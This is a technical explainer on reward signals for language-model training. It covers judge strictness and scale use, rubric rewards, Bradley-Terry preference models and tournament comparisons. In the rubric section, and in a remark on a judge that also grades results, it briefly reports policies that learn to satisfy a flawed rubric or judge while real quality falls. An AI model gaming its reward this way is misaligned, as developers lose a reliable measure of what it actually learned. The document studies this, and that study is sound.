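Language-model judges differ in strictness far more than trained people do. Sunkavalli had twelve of them score 977 practice essays for Brazil's national school-leaving exam, which are marked out of 1,000. The judges' average scores ranged from 189 points below the human marks (Claude Sonnet 4.6) to 30 points above them (Llama 3.3 70B). On four sets of English essays, two trained human raters differed by about 1% of the score range, while the strictest and most lenient judges differed by 15% to 33%. Correlation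 with human marks doesn't measure these differences in strictness, because adding a constant to every score leaves it unchanged. All twelve judges had correlations between 0.47 and 0.56.

Correcting the offsets removed only a small part of the error. With 100 human-marked essays for calibration, subtracting each judge's average offset reduced the root-mean-square error from 191 points to 160. Correcting the stretch as well reduced it to 154, which is too close to 160 to be a clear improvement. The remaining error comes from disagreement about particular essays and from errors in the human marks. The stretch also depended on the task. On two of the English essay sets, the judges compressed the scale by scoring weak essays too generously relative to strong ones. On a third set they didn't, and on the fourth the pattern was reversed.

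Much of this doesn't matter within a training group, because the same judge normally scores all the rollouts for a prompt, so its offset and stretch cancel out of the advantages. (In Dr. GRPO only the offset cancels, so a judge with a larger stretch produces larger updates.) Offsets cause problems when ratings from different raters go into one training set. If raters receive responses at random, their offsets add noise. If a strict rater scores most of one model's responses, the reward model may learn that this model's style is bad.

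A fixed pass mark also brings the offset back. At a threshold of 600 points, 56% of all the essays passed on their human marks but failed on the marks from Amazon's Nova Lite. After calibration this fell to 10%, but a further 16% passed when they should have failed.

### How much of the scale raters use

Judges scoring responses from 0 to 100 don't use most of the 101 possible scores. In *The Format is the Filter*, Gondara, Novikova and colleagues (2026) had three judges score 15,406 responses to 4,000 prompts. Each judge used only 33 to 37 different scores. Multiples of five made up about 75% of one judge's scores and more than 95% of the scores of each of the other two.

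Even a count of 35 values is misleading if a few of them account for most of the scores. Gondara and colleagues therefore calculate an effective number of levels, which is 1 divided by the probability that two randomly chosen responses get the same score. If raters used each point on a five-point scale equally often, that probability would be one in five, and the scale would have five effective levels.

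| Scale | Effective levels | Prompts with a tie for the top score |
|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | 1.7 to 2.0 | 77–78% |
| 1 to 5 | 3.3 to 4.2 | 60–66% |
| 0 to 100 | 7.0 to 9.9 | 40–47% |

Going from a 5-point scale to a 101-point scale roughly doubled or tripled the number of effective levels. The judges in this test always gave their single most likely score. A common way to get finer scores is to average the possible scores, weighted by the probability the judge assigns to each. For example, a judge that assigns a 60% probability to a 4 and 40% to a 5 gives a score of 4.4.

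Human ratings can bunch even more. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports human ratings of machine-written summaries in SummEval, a standard dataset with a five-point scale. For fluency, 88% of the ratings were a 5, which comes to about 1.3 effective levels by the formula above. That is fewer than the two from a yes/no question whose answers split evenly. The coherence ratings, on the same scale, had 3.9. The fluency ratings may have bunched because most of the summaries were fluent, but a reward model trained on those ratings would still have little to learn from.

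Some judges give similar scores to responses that differ in quality. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested judges on pairs in which GPT-4 had preferred one response. Llama 70B, scoring each response separately from 1 to 5, gave the preferred one a higher score in 50.1% of pairs. Counting ties as correct raised this to 92.6%, so the two scores were equal in more than 40% of pairs. *HelpSteer2-Preference* found a similar problem with human ratings, as annotators often consistently preferred one of two responses with equal ratings.

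The spread of scores depends on the judge as well as the scale. In *Judging What We Cannot Solve* (2026), judges scored solutions to research-level mathematics problems from 1 to 10. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS models used much of the range, while two Qwen models put most of their scores near 10. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) describes a Llama judge that gave almost everything an 8.

When a judge uses only two values on a ten-point scale, the reward is binary for training purposes. If the judge gives seven rollouts an 8 and one a 7, the advantages are the same as if seven had passed and one had failed. The update is the same whether the one-point gap reflects a serious flaw or a slight doubt.

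Changing the numbers on the scale can change the judgements. *Same Judgement, Different Scores* (2026) gave the judge the same instructions and varied only the range of numbers. When the scores were rescaled to 100 points, 14.2% differed by more than 10 points from those on a five-point scale. Li and colleagues compared scales of 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 with twelve people and six judges, all of whom could give fractional scores. They measured agreement between the average human and average judge scores with the intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scores match exactly. It was 0.85 on the 0–5 scale, 0.81 on 0–10 and 0.84 on 0–100. The wider ranges did not improve agreement, though the differences were small and the best scale varied between tasks.

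The meaning of a score also shifts from prompt to prompt. An 80 may be a weak answer to an easy question, or the best that any model can do on a hard one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, had GPT-5 score four responses to each of 5,000 prompts from 0 to 100. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in its scores. Across all responses, the scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but among responses to the same prompt it was only 0.27. Choosing the response with the highest score gained just 21% of what a perfect choice would have gained over a random one. Since the group baseline removes differences between prompts, the lower correlation is the relevant one for training. (How widely a reward model spreads its scores within a prompt, its reward variance, comes up again in the section on reliability.)

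Standards also drift over time. Kharyal and colleagues note that people adjust their standards as they see more examples, so a robot's walk that was rated "good" early on may later be rated "okay". AI judges change when their developers update them. In Sunkavalli's test, replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points out of 1,000. If old and new ratings were mixed in one dataset, the model would be trained partly on when each response was rated.

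### Scoring the same response twice

Noise shows up when a rater scores the same thing again, but there is little recent data on this for human raters. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, then saw some of the same pairs much later with the order reversed. They gave exactly the same rating in 16 of 24 cases for overall similarity and 19 of 24 for similarity of meaning. The sample is small, and ratings of quality may be more or less stable than ratings of similarity.

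How consistently a judge repeats its scores depends partly on its temperature, which sets how randomly a language model picks each word. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) ran Claude Haiku 4.5 three times at temperature zero, where the model always picks the most likely word, and 94% of its scores were identical in all three runs. Sunkavalli used a temperature of 0.7 and found that this setting caused 38% to 100% of the variation between a judge's repeated scores.

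Small variations in a judge's scores can change which response ranks first when the responses are similar. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) had a judge score eight successive attempts at transcribing each of 39 tables, scoring each attempt three times. All three scores agreed in 68.6% of cases, and the average gap between the highest and lowest was only 2.6 points. But the attempts were so close in quality that the same attempt or attempts scored highest all three times for only 41% of the tables. Training groups have the same problem because their rollouts come from one policy and are often similar.

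A judge can also spread its scores widely without measuring real differences in quality. In *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, a Llama 3.1 judge used all five points for fluency, although people had given nearly all the summaries a 5. Its ratings had about four effective levels. In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) ran three judges, including a Llama 3.1 model, three times each on summaries from the same dataset. All three reproduced their own fluency ratings poorly, so some of the spread in the Llama judge's scores was probably noise.

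A judge can be consistent without being accurate, for example by giving every response an 8. *From Citations to Contributions* (2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 reproduced its own scores for research papers more closely than human annotators did, and warns that a model can repeat the same bias on every run. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Haiku agreed almost perfectly with itself but only moderately with a second judge. Averaging repeated calls makes a score steadier, as shown in the section on averaging, but doesn't change how strict the judge is or which qualities it favors.

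### Rubric rewards

Instead of asking for an overall number, developers can give the judge a list of yes/no criteria and add up the results. With $K$ criteria, the reward is

$$r=\frac{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k v_k}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}w_k}$$

where $v_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_k$ is the criterion's weight. Take a question about sudden chest pain, and suppose the rubric gives 5 points for advising the user to call an ambulance, 3 for naming other warning signs and 1 for plain language. A response that meets only the first criterion gets 5/9, or 0.56. One that meets the other two gets 4/9, or 0.44.

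The number of possible totals depends on the weights. Three criteria with equal weights give four totals (none, one, two or three met), while weights of 5, 3 and 1 give eight. More totals mean fewer ties. If each response has an independent 50% chance of meeting each of five equally weighted criteria, two responses tie about 25% of the time, compared with 50% for a single yes/no question. Real rubrics reduce ties by less than this, because good responses tend to meet many criteria together and some criteria are met by nearly every response.

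A rubric reward can be wrong because the judge gives a wrong verdict or because the rubric has the wrong criteria. If the judge wrongly credits the second response with advising an ambulance, its reward jumps from 0.44 to 1. A more accurate judge would fix that. But suppose the first response also recommends a dangerous dose of a drug, and no criterion mentions doses. The response still gets 0.56 even if every verdict is correct. Subtracting the group average doesn't remove this error, even though the whole group shares the rubric, because only some of the responses contain the dangerous advice.

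Gupta and Joshi report measurements of both kinds of error. On medical rubrics, a weak judge credited 10.3% of the criteria that a panel of frontier models marked unmet and rejected 6.8% of those the panel marked met. On science rubrics, the rates were 19.8% and 4.4%. Policies trained on rubrics written without a reference answer scored 32.0 on HealthBench, a benchmark of medical conversations, while those trained on reference-based rubrics scored 35.9.

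One training experiment in their survey separates the two sources of error. The researchers trained policies on medical rubrics with either a weak or a strong judge, then checked the criteria for which each policy gained new credit during training. Under the weak judge, the share of this new credit that was mistaken rose from 39% to 65% as training went on. Under the strong judge, it did not rise. But when other judges compared the responses without seeing the rubric, they preferred the original model's on 78.4% of prompts. The policy had become worse at things the rubric left out while learning to meet its criteria.

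## Pairwise preferences: a choice between two responses

A pairwise preference records which of two responses to the same prompt a person or a language model prefers. A strict rater and a lenient one can give the same preference, because a rater's strictness affects both responses equally and doesn't change their order. This removes one of the main problems with scalar ratings. However, a preference doesn't show how good either response is, because a rater comparing two wrong answers still picks one.

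To use preferences as rewards, developers have to turn them into scores. The basic idea comes from the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in 1927 that the quality a person perceives varies a little from one occasion to the next, and that the person picks whichever item seems better at that moment. In 1952 the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published a model with a simpler formula, which most reward models trained on preferences now use.

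### From choices to scores

The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a positive strength $u$ and makes its chance of winning proportional to that strength:

$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{u_A}{u_A+u_B}$$

Here $A\succ B$ means that A beats B. A response with three times its rival's strength wins three times out of four. Because strengths have to be positive, it is easier to work with their logarithms. Writing $u=e^{r}$ and dividing the top and bottom by $e^{r_A}$ gives

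$$P(A\succ B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}=\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

where $r$ is the response's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1. Two responses with equal scores each win half the time. A difference of 1 gives the better response a win rate of $1/(1+e^{-1})$, or 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Each further point multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

To fit the scores, training minimises

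$$L=-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l)$$

where $r_w$ is the score of the preferred response and $r_l$ that of the other. If the preferred response already leads by 1, the loss is 0.31. If the two are level it is 0.69, and if the preferred response trails by 1 it is 1.31. As with yes/no labels, the best prediction over many judgements is the observed share: if 73% of people prefer A, the best gap is 1.

Datasets rarely contain many judgements of the same pair, however. *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2025) contrasts reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between the answers of two language models. The site's data covered 130 models and 1.7 million votes, so each model was in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In a typical reward-modelling dataset, each response appears in just one pair. One win or loss is far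 too little to determine a response's score, so the reward model has to learn which features of a text are associated with winning and use them to score texts that nobody has compared.

### No common zero across prompts

Since only the difference between two scores counts, each prompt can have its own constant without any change in the loss:

$$r'(x,y)=r(x,y)+c(x)$$

Suppose two answers to a cooking question score 3 and 2, and two answers to a physics question score −4 and −5. Both gaps are 1, so the predicted win rate is the same for both pairs, and scores of 40 and 39 for the physics answers would fit the data equally well. The preferences therefore don't support ranking the losing cooking answer above the winning physics answer, even though its score is higher. Any order across prompts comes from the reward model's architecture and the way it generalises.

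$c(x)$ cancels out of GRPO's advantages, but it matters when a developer discards all responses scoring below a fixed threshold, because that threshold can be stricter on some prompts than on others.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a method from 2023 that trains the policy on pairs without a separate reward model, depends on this missing zero. For a policy trained with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the reward that it maximises is

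$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+c(x)$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the reference copy. Nobody can compute $c(x)$ directly, since it involves a sum over all possible texts. But it cancels when one response's reward is subtracted from another's, so DPO can put the log-ratios straight into the Bradley-Terry loss.

Comparing responses to different prompts would determine the prompts' constants relative to one another. Sun and colleagues tried this with reward models in place of human annotators, and the resulting scores were better for picking good responses than scores from ordinary pairs. People might find these comparisons much harder, since they would have to decide, for example, whether a good recipe is better than a mediocre proof.

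### Easy pairs and close pairs

When one response is clearly better, nearly everybody picks it, so the label is reliable but adds little to what we could have guessed. We could learn something new from a label on two responses of similar quality, but that label is nearly random.

The Bradley-Terry model makes this precise. Let $p$ be the probability that A wins. If A wins, the log-probability of the outcome rises with the gap at a rate of $1-p$. If A loses, it falls at a rate of $p$. The average square of this slope is

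$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p)$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher information. The larger it is, the fewer labels it takes to measure the gap to a given precision. It peaks at 0.25 for an even pair and falls to 0.018 for a gap of 4, where the better response wins 98% of the time. Measuring a gap of 4 therefore takes about fourteen times as many labels as measuring a gap of zero to the same precision.

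Sun and colleagues derive a bound on a reward model's error in which $p(1-p)$ appears in the denominator, and conclude that annotators should compare responses of relatively similar quality. But in their experiments, reward models often failed to learn anything useful from pairs made of the two middle-ranked responses out of ten. Pairs made of the best and worst responses worked much better.

The conflict goes away because $p(1-p)$ is the label's information about the gap between these two responses, while a reward model has to learn what makes responses good in general. Two equally good responses give no evidence about that. Suppose a response's score is its number of correct facts times an unknown weight, whose true value is 1. If the two responses differ by $d$ correct facts, the label's information about the weight is $d^2p(1-p)$, which is zero when $d=0$.

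| Gap | Better response wins | Information about this gap | Information about the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| 2.4 | 92% | 0.08 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 0.002 | 0.09 |

In this simple case, the most useful pairs are those where the better response wins 92% of the time, so about one label in twelve is wrong. A real reward model has many weights to learn, and responses far apart in quality usually differ in many ways at once, which makes it harder to tell which difference mattered. The best gap in quality will therefore vary, but it is neither zero nor very large.

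Ordinary datasets may contain too many pairs with close scores. In the data that Sun and colleagues used, randomly chosen pairs of responses to the same prompt had scores about as close, on average, as deliberately similar pairs. Comparing responses to different prompts helped most in these cases because it produced larger score gaps.

### How often people agree

The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's labelers was high for its time. For Anthropic's dataset of the same year, agreement between the company's researchers and its crowd workers was about 63%, and other early preference datasets mostly fell between 60% and 70%. These rates understate the quality of a single label, because either person can be the one who departs from the majority. If each person sides with the majority with probability $p$, two people agree with probability $p^2+(1-p)^2$. An agreement rate of 72.6% then means that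 84% of labels match the majority, and a rate of 63% means that 75% do. (This treats all pairs as equally hard, when in fact agreement is high on some and close to chance on others.)

In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how assistants should use what they remember about a user, ten people judged 75 pairs of responses again after three days and preferred the same response in 68.0% of cases. The rate was 73.9% where they had first called one response "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". The second rate comes from only 29 pairs, 17 of which were judged the same way, and is hard to distinguish from chance. The study then left the "slightly better" pairs out of its tests. These people contradicted themselves about as often as InstructGPT's labelers contradicted one another. The tasks differ and the sample is small, but the similarity suggests that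 much of the disagreement in preference data is random rather than a difference in taste.

Annotators also differ in taste. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) analysed MultiPref, in which two crowd workers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs. The two experts gave different verdicts on 50.1% of the pairs, but this rate appears to count a tie as a third verdict, so it isn't comparable with the older figures. The 2,885 pairs where the crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the experts are better evidence of differing taste. The two groups chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these. Some of those disagreements will be due to chance, since two people can easily make the same mistake, but the pairs with agreement inside each group are also the easier ones.

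The choice of annotators did not change the ranking of the six language models that wrote the responses. The opposite verdicts largely cancelled out in each model's average. A reward model trains on the individual verdicts, so Jha suspects, but has not tested, that the choice of annotators matters more when training one.

### Where a single score fails

Two assumptions of the Bradley-Terry model are not quite true. It assumes that a single score per response explains everyone's choices, and that mistakes become vanishingly rare as the gap between the two responses' scores grows.

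People press the wrong button on easy pairs too. The strength with which a label pulls on the gap is one minus the probability that the reward model gave to that outcome. With a gap of 4, a correct label pulls with a strength of 0.018 and a flipped one with 0.982, so one slip offsets about 55 correct labels. (The section on averaging works out what such flips do to the fitted scores.)

The size of a gap also depends on how reliably people notice that one response is better, as well as on how much better it is. If two essays are identical except for a typo in one title, almost everyone will choose the clean copy, so the fitted gap is large even though the difference is trivial. Two conflicting answers to a difficult legal question may differ enormously in value and still have a small gap, because few annotators can tell which is right and their votes split.

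Cycles are another problem. Suppose that three people rank three responses as follows:

- Ana: A, B, C
- Ben: B, C, A
- Cleo: C, A, B

Of the three people, two prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, because A would have to score above B, B above C and C above A. The best Bradley-Terry fit gives all three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. The cycle arises because the three people want different things, even though each person's preferences are consistent.

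Even without a cycle, a single score can hide disagreement between users. If 60% of users always want short answers and 40% always want long ones, the fitted gap is 0.4 in favour of short answers. The gap would be the same if every user were nearly indifferent and chose the short answer 60% of the time. A policy that maximises the score will write short answers in both cases, which hardly matters if users are nearly indifferent but otherwise gives 40% of them the wrong length every time. One label per pair isn't enough to tell the two cases apart. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses datasets with several labels per pair to train reward models that predict a spread as well as an average score.

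### Ties and graded preferences

Many datasets let annotators mark a tie or choose between "slightly better" and "much better", but much of this information goes unused. *Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, whose annotators used four levels of preference. The developers merged the top two levels and discarded the rest.

Discarding ties loses the pairs known to have a small gap in quality, while forcing a choice makes their labels random. Annotators also differ in how often they declare ties, with rates ranging from 0% to 25.7% in *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), a study of aesthetic judgements.

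Whether the lost strength of preference matters depends on how the score is used. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order, which is enough for picking the best of several. But advantages also depend on the distances between scores. In a group with scores of 1, 2 and 3, the middle response has an advantage of zero. If the scores are 1, 2 and 9, its advantage is −0.56, even though the order is the same.

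*Beyond Binary Preferences* (Afsharrad, Zhou et al., 2026) describes three common ways to add preference strength to the Bradley-Terry loss. In the table, $\Delta$ is the preferred response's lead over the other response.

| Method | Loss | Hand-set values, strongest preference first |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | $-\log\sigma(\Delta-m)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1, 0 |
| Scaled | $-m\log\sigma(\Delta)$ | $m$ = 3, 2, 1 |
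| Soft label | $-p\log\sigma(\Delta)-(1-p)\log\sigma(-\Delta)$ | $p$ = 0.95, 0.85, 0.75, 0.65 |

The margin loss requires a bigger lead when the preference is strong. The scaled loss gives a strong preference more weight, as if several people had expressed it. The soft label sets a target lead, where the loss is smallest, of 2.9 for the strongest level and 0.6 for the weakest. All three are heuristics with numbers that developers choose by hand, and the margin and scaled losses aren't based on a model of how a person decides between "better" and "slightly better".

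Liu and colleagues interpret the soft-label loss by assuming that the label, read as a number, equals on average the share of the population that prefers the first response. Rating the first response "slightly better" should then mean that 75% of people would prefer it, and they suggest telling annotators this.

Allowing ties helps because it lowers the variance of the labels. Suppose 80% of people choose A when ties aren't allowed. A yes/no label is then 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise, so its mean is 0.8 and its variance is 0.16. If ties count as 0.5, a label can be 1 with probability 0.6 and 0.5 with probability 0.4. The mean is still 0.8, but the variance is only 0.06. In the long run, the reward model learns the same thing from either kind of label, but it needs fewer labels when ties are allowed.

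To test this, Liu and colleagues used a large reward model to simulate annotators and trained small reward models on their labels. They measured the small models' accuracy on RewardBench, which was not a source of the training data.

| Possible labels | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 2 2B |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 76.7% | 82.4% |
| Three, including a tie | 80.2% | 85.8% |
| Five | 81.0% | 85.8% |
| The exact share | 81.9% | 87.0% |

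Most of the gain came from adding the tie. On held-out pairs from the training dataset, all versions scored between 93% and 94%. The simulated annotators were built to satisfy the assumption about averages, but real people may say "slightly better" whether 55% or 90% of the population would agree.

A second experiment kept the number of pairs fixed and varied the share of ties. Accuracy on RewardBench showed no clear trend between 0% and 75% ties, but the predicted probabilities became much more realistic, because ties stop the reward model from assigning large score gaps to small differences. Training failed when every pair was a tie, because a model can fit such data perfectly by giving every response the same score.

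Afsharrad and colleagues learn the meaning of each level from the data. In their ordinal model, thresholds divide the range of possible gaps into one interval per label, and the probability of a label at level $k$ or below is

$$P(z\le k)=\sigma(\zeta_k-\Delta)$$

where $z$ is the label, $\Delta$ is now the first response's lead, and $\zeta_k$ is the threshold at the top of level $k$. Take five levels with thresholds at −2, −0.5, 0.5 and 2. If the first response leads by 1, the probabilities are:

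| Much worse | Slightly worse | Tie | Slightly better | Much better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14% | 20% | 35% | 27% |

The loss is the negative log probability of the label the annotator chose. Training adjusts the scores and thresholds together, with a penalty on large thresholds. Without the penalty, once every pair was in its correct interval, scaling up all the scores and thresholds by the same factor would keep lowering the loss. With three levels, this is a model of ties that Rao and Kupper published in 1967. Liu and colleagues had considered that model and rejected it, partly because they expected it to be awkward to extend to more levels.

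Afsharrad and colleagues trained three base models on people's graded preferences from Nvidia's HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 datasets and tested them on two benchmarks. Their best version, in which the thresholds are symmetrical around zero, had the highest average in seven of the twelve combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, but in two of those seven it led the best heuristic by 0.3 points or less. These results are more modest than their description of consistent improvements suggests.

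The ordinal model was clearly better at predicting the strength of a preference. On 448 test pairs with seven levels of preference, its prediction was within one level 72.5% of the time, compared with at most 48.7% for a heuristic model with thresholds added after training. When the ordinal model ranked a pair wrongly, the error averaged 0.5 points, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. Part of that difference may only reflect the smaller scale of the ordinal model's scores, since the penalty on thresholds discourages large scores. GRPO would undo any such shrinkage when it divides by the standard deviation.

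### Comparisons during training

*ArenaRL* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains why some developers have a judge compare rollouts during training. As a policy improves, its rollouts become more alike, and a judge scoring them one by one may put them all between 0.8 and 0.9. In the paper's experiment, a judge scored one such group repeatedly, and the noise in each rollout's score was about as large as the differences between rollouts.

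The simplest remedy is to compare every rollout with every other and use the win rate as the reward:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\mathbb{1}[\,i\text{ beats }j\,]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. If the judge ranks eight rollouts consistently, their rewards are 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, and their advantages run from −1.53 to +1.53. These numbers are the same whether the rollouts differ hugely or hardly at all. Dr. GRPO's omission of the division doesn't help, because the ranking has already fixed the spread. Win rates therefore cure bunched scores, but they also give a full-sized update to a group whose order is mostly noise.

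The average win rate in a group is always one half, so the reward can't show whether the policy is improving. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore measures improvement on a separate benchmark.

A judge's verdict can depend on which response comes first. When Jha had three judges compare the same responses in both orders, they reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of pairs. ArenaRL's judge scores both responses in both orders and adds up the scores, which cancels a constant bonus for coming first but doubles the number of judge calls, from 28 to 56 with eight rollouts. The output format can matter as much as the order. When Jha changed only whether a judge answered in a structured format or with a single symbol, its verdicts in the two formats matched on 47.2% of pairs.

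Several schemes reduce the number of comparisons. Comparing each rollout with a single anchor takes seven comparisons for a group of eight, but gives only indirect evidence about how the other seven rank among themselves. A knockout tournament also takes seven, but two strong rollouts may meet in the first round. ArenaRL uses the anchor comparisons to seed the tournament, so that the strongest rollouts start far apart in the bracket. Zhang and colleagues report that, with this seeding, the advantages are nearly as accurate as those from all 28 comparisons.

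Yang and colleagues instead repeat a randomly drawn tournament several times and add up the wins. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write research reports and scored it after one and two passes through the data. It scored 32.1 before training.

| Reward | Judge calls per prompt | Hours for first pass | Score after one pass | Score after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, average of five methods | 8 | 11 | 39.0 | 39.8 |
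| All pairs | 28 | 89 | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| 1 tournament | 7 | 60 | 42.4 | 50.2 |
| 2 tournaments | 14 | 63 | 51.0 | 53.0 |
| 3 tournaments | 21 | 68 | 52.3 | 47.8 |
| 4 tournaments | 28 | 73 | 46.3 | 55.0 |

Comparisons did better than separate scores on average, but took at least five times as long. The smaller differences are hard to trust because each comparison result comes from a single training run. Going from three tournaments to four lowered the score by 6 points after one pass and raised it by 7 after two. The best of the five separate-score methods reached 50.7 after two passes, level with comparing all pairs. The model that graded the final reports was also the judge during training, so some of the gain may come from learning to produce what that judge scores highly.

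*Open Rubric System* (OpenRS; Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2026) combines comparisons with a rubric. It picks one rollout at random as the anchor and compares each of the others with it. The judge lists the differences between the two responses, writes weighted criteria based on them, and scores the non-anchor response on each criterion from −2 (much worse than the anchor) to +2 (much better). The reward is the weighted average of these scores. For example, if a response scores +1 on accuracy (weight 5), −1 on clarity (weight 3) and +2 on tone (weight 1), the reward is (5 − 3 + 2)/9, or about 0.44. Programs then add or subtract points for requirements they can check, such as a word limit.

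Because the judge writes new criteria for every pair, it may assess two rollouts in one group on different grounds. An unusually weak anchor also pushes many verdicts to +2, so better and worse responses get the same score. Subtracting the group average doesn't correct either problem.

Jia and colleagues trained the same policy on the same data with three different rewards. The average score on five benchmarks was 68.4 with a scalar reward model, 69.4 when the OpenRS judge scored responses separately, and 71.3 when it compared them. The 1.9-point difference between the last two is the best estimate of the gain from comparing responses. Nearly all of the gain over the scalar reward model came from two benchmarks, and the score on one of the others fell by a point. The judge needed 128 GPUs, and scoring took 45% of each training step, longer than generating the rollouts took.

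*PaTaRM* (Jian, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) uses comparisons earlier, to train the judge. It trains a language model on human or AI preferences to score one response at a time, so policy training needs no comparisons. During the judge's training, it writes several separate evaluations of each response in a pair, each ending in a score. An evaluation of the preferred response earns a reward if its score is above the rejected response's average, and an evaluation of the rejected response earns one if its score is below the preferred response's average. The reward is 1.2 for a margin of up to 2 points and 1.4 for a larger margin.

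Suppose the preferred response gets scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 5 and 4. The averages are 6.5 and 5.5. The evaluation that gave the preferred response an 8 gets a reward of 1.4, those that gave it a 7 and a 6 get 1.2 each, and the one that gave it a 5 gets 0. Reinforcement learning then makes evaluations like the first three more likely.

Jian and colleagues compared PaTaRM with a Bradley-Terry model trained on the same pairs. PaTaRM was less accurate on RewardBench and more accurate on RM-Bench. Each was also used to choose the best of eight answers from a small model. PaTaRM's choices beat a fixed opponent 20.0% of the time, compared with 14.7% for the Bradley-Terry model's choices and 14.2% for random ones. With answers from the stronger GPT-4o-mini, both won 59.9% of the time. As the reward for training a 7-billion-parameter policy, PaTaRM raised the policy's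 score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 40.1 to 49.2. A public Bradley-Terry reward model raised it to 46.7, but that model had a different base and different training data, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the method.

PaTaRM's scores look like absolute ratings, but the preferences used to train the judge don't set a common zero point. Training rewards the judge for scoring the preferred response above the other, and the reward would be the same if both scores were three points higher. Anything that makes a 7 on one prompt comparable with a 7 on another must come from the written criteria and what the judge had already learned.

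## The three formats compared on equal terms

One way to compare the formats fairly is to count how many judgements each needs to answer the same question. Take two responses whose true quality differs by half the standard deviation of the noise in a single judgement. How many judgements does it take before the measured difference is twice its standard error, which is the typical size of the error in an estimate? (Statisticians often treat a difference of two standard errors as unlikely to be due to chance.)

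Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise, so that the gap in quality is $\sigma/2$. If each response gets $n$ ratings, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. With 32 ratings each, the standard error is $\sigma/4$, or half the gap, so the task takes 64 ratings in total.

For comparisons, we can use Thurstone's model. The noise in the difference between the two perceived qualities is $\sqrt2\,\sigma$, so the better response wins with probability

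$$P(A\succ B)=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sigma/2}{\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)=\Phi(0.354)=0.638$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that normally distributed noise falls below $z$ standard deviations. This win rate is 0.138 above one half. Over $n$ comparisons, the share of wins has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.638\times0.362/n}$, which drops to half of 0.138 at 49 comparisons.

A yes/no label records only whether a response's perceived quality is above a threshold. If the threshold is midway between the two responses, the better one passes 59.9% of the time and the other 40.1%, and separating them takes about 100 labels. If the threshold is two standard deviations higher, the pass rates fall to 4.0% and 1.2%, and separating them takes about 520 labels.

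Now suppose every rating comes from a different rater, and the raters' offsets have the same variance as the noise. The variance of a rating doubles, and so does the number of ratings needed. Comparisons aren't affected, because the offset cancels.

| Format | Judgements, equally strict raters | Judgements, raters of varying strictness | Responses read, varying strictness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 64 | 128 | 128 |
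| Comparisons | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| Yes/no, threshold midway | 100 | 200 | 200 |
| Yes/no, threshold two standard deviations away | 520 | 440 | 440 |

(Varying strictness slightly helps when the threshold is far away, because some raters are lenient enough to bring it closer to the responses.)

Each comparison requires reading two responses, so 49 comparisons take 98 readings. Ratings require fewer readings than comparisons when raters are equally strict, but more once the raters' offsets vary more than about 0.7 times as much as the noise. If each rater scores both responses, however, the offset cancels out of the ratings too, and 64 ratings are enough again. Developers can therefore get one of the main benefits of comparisons by having the same rater score all the responses to a prompt.

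The calculation assumes that people make the same errors in every format. On that assumption, a comparison records only which of two ratings is higher. It therefore carries less information than the pair of ratings, so it takes 49 comparisons to match 32 pairs.

### How accurately people compare and score

Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014), in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?*, tested that assumption on seven tasks with paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. For each task, they randomly assigned 100 people either to give a number for each item or to say which of two items had the larger number. They converted each person's numbers into pairwise choices, counting a tie as half an error, and compared the two groups' error rates.

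| Task | Errors, comparing | Errors, scoring | Time, comparing | Time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
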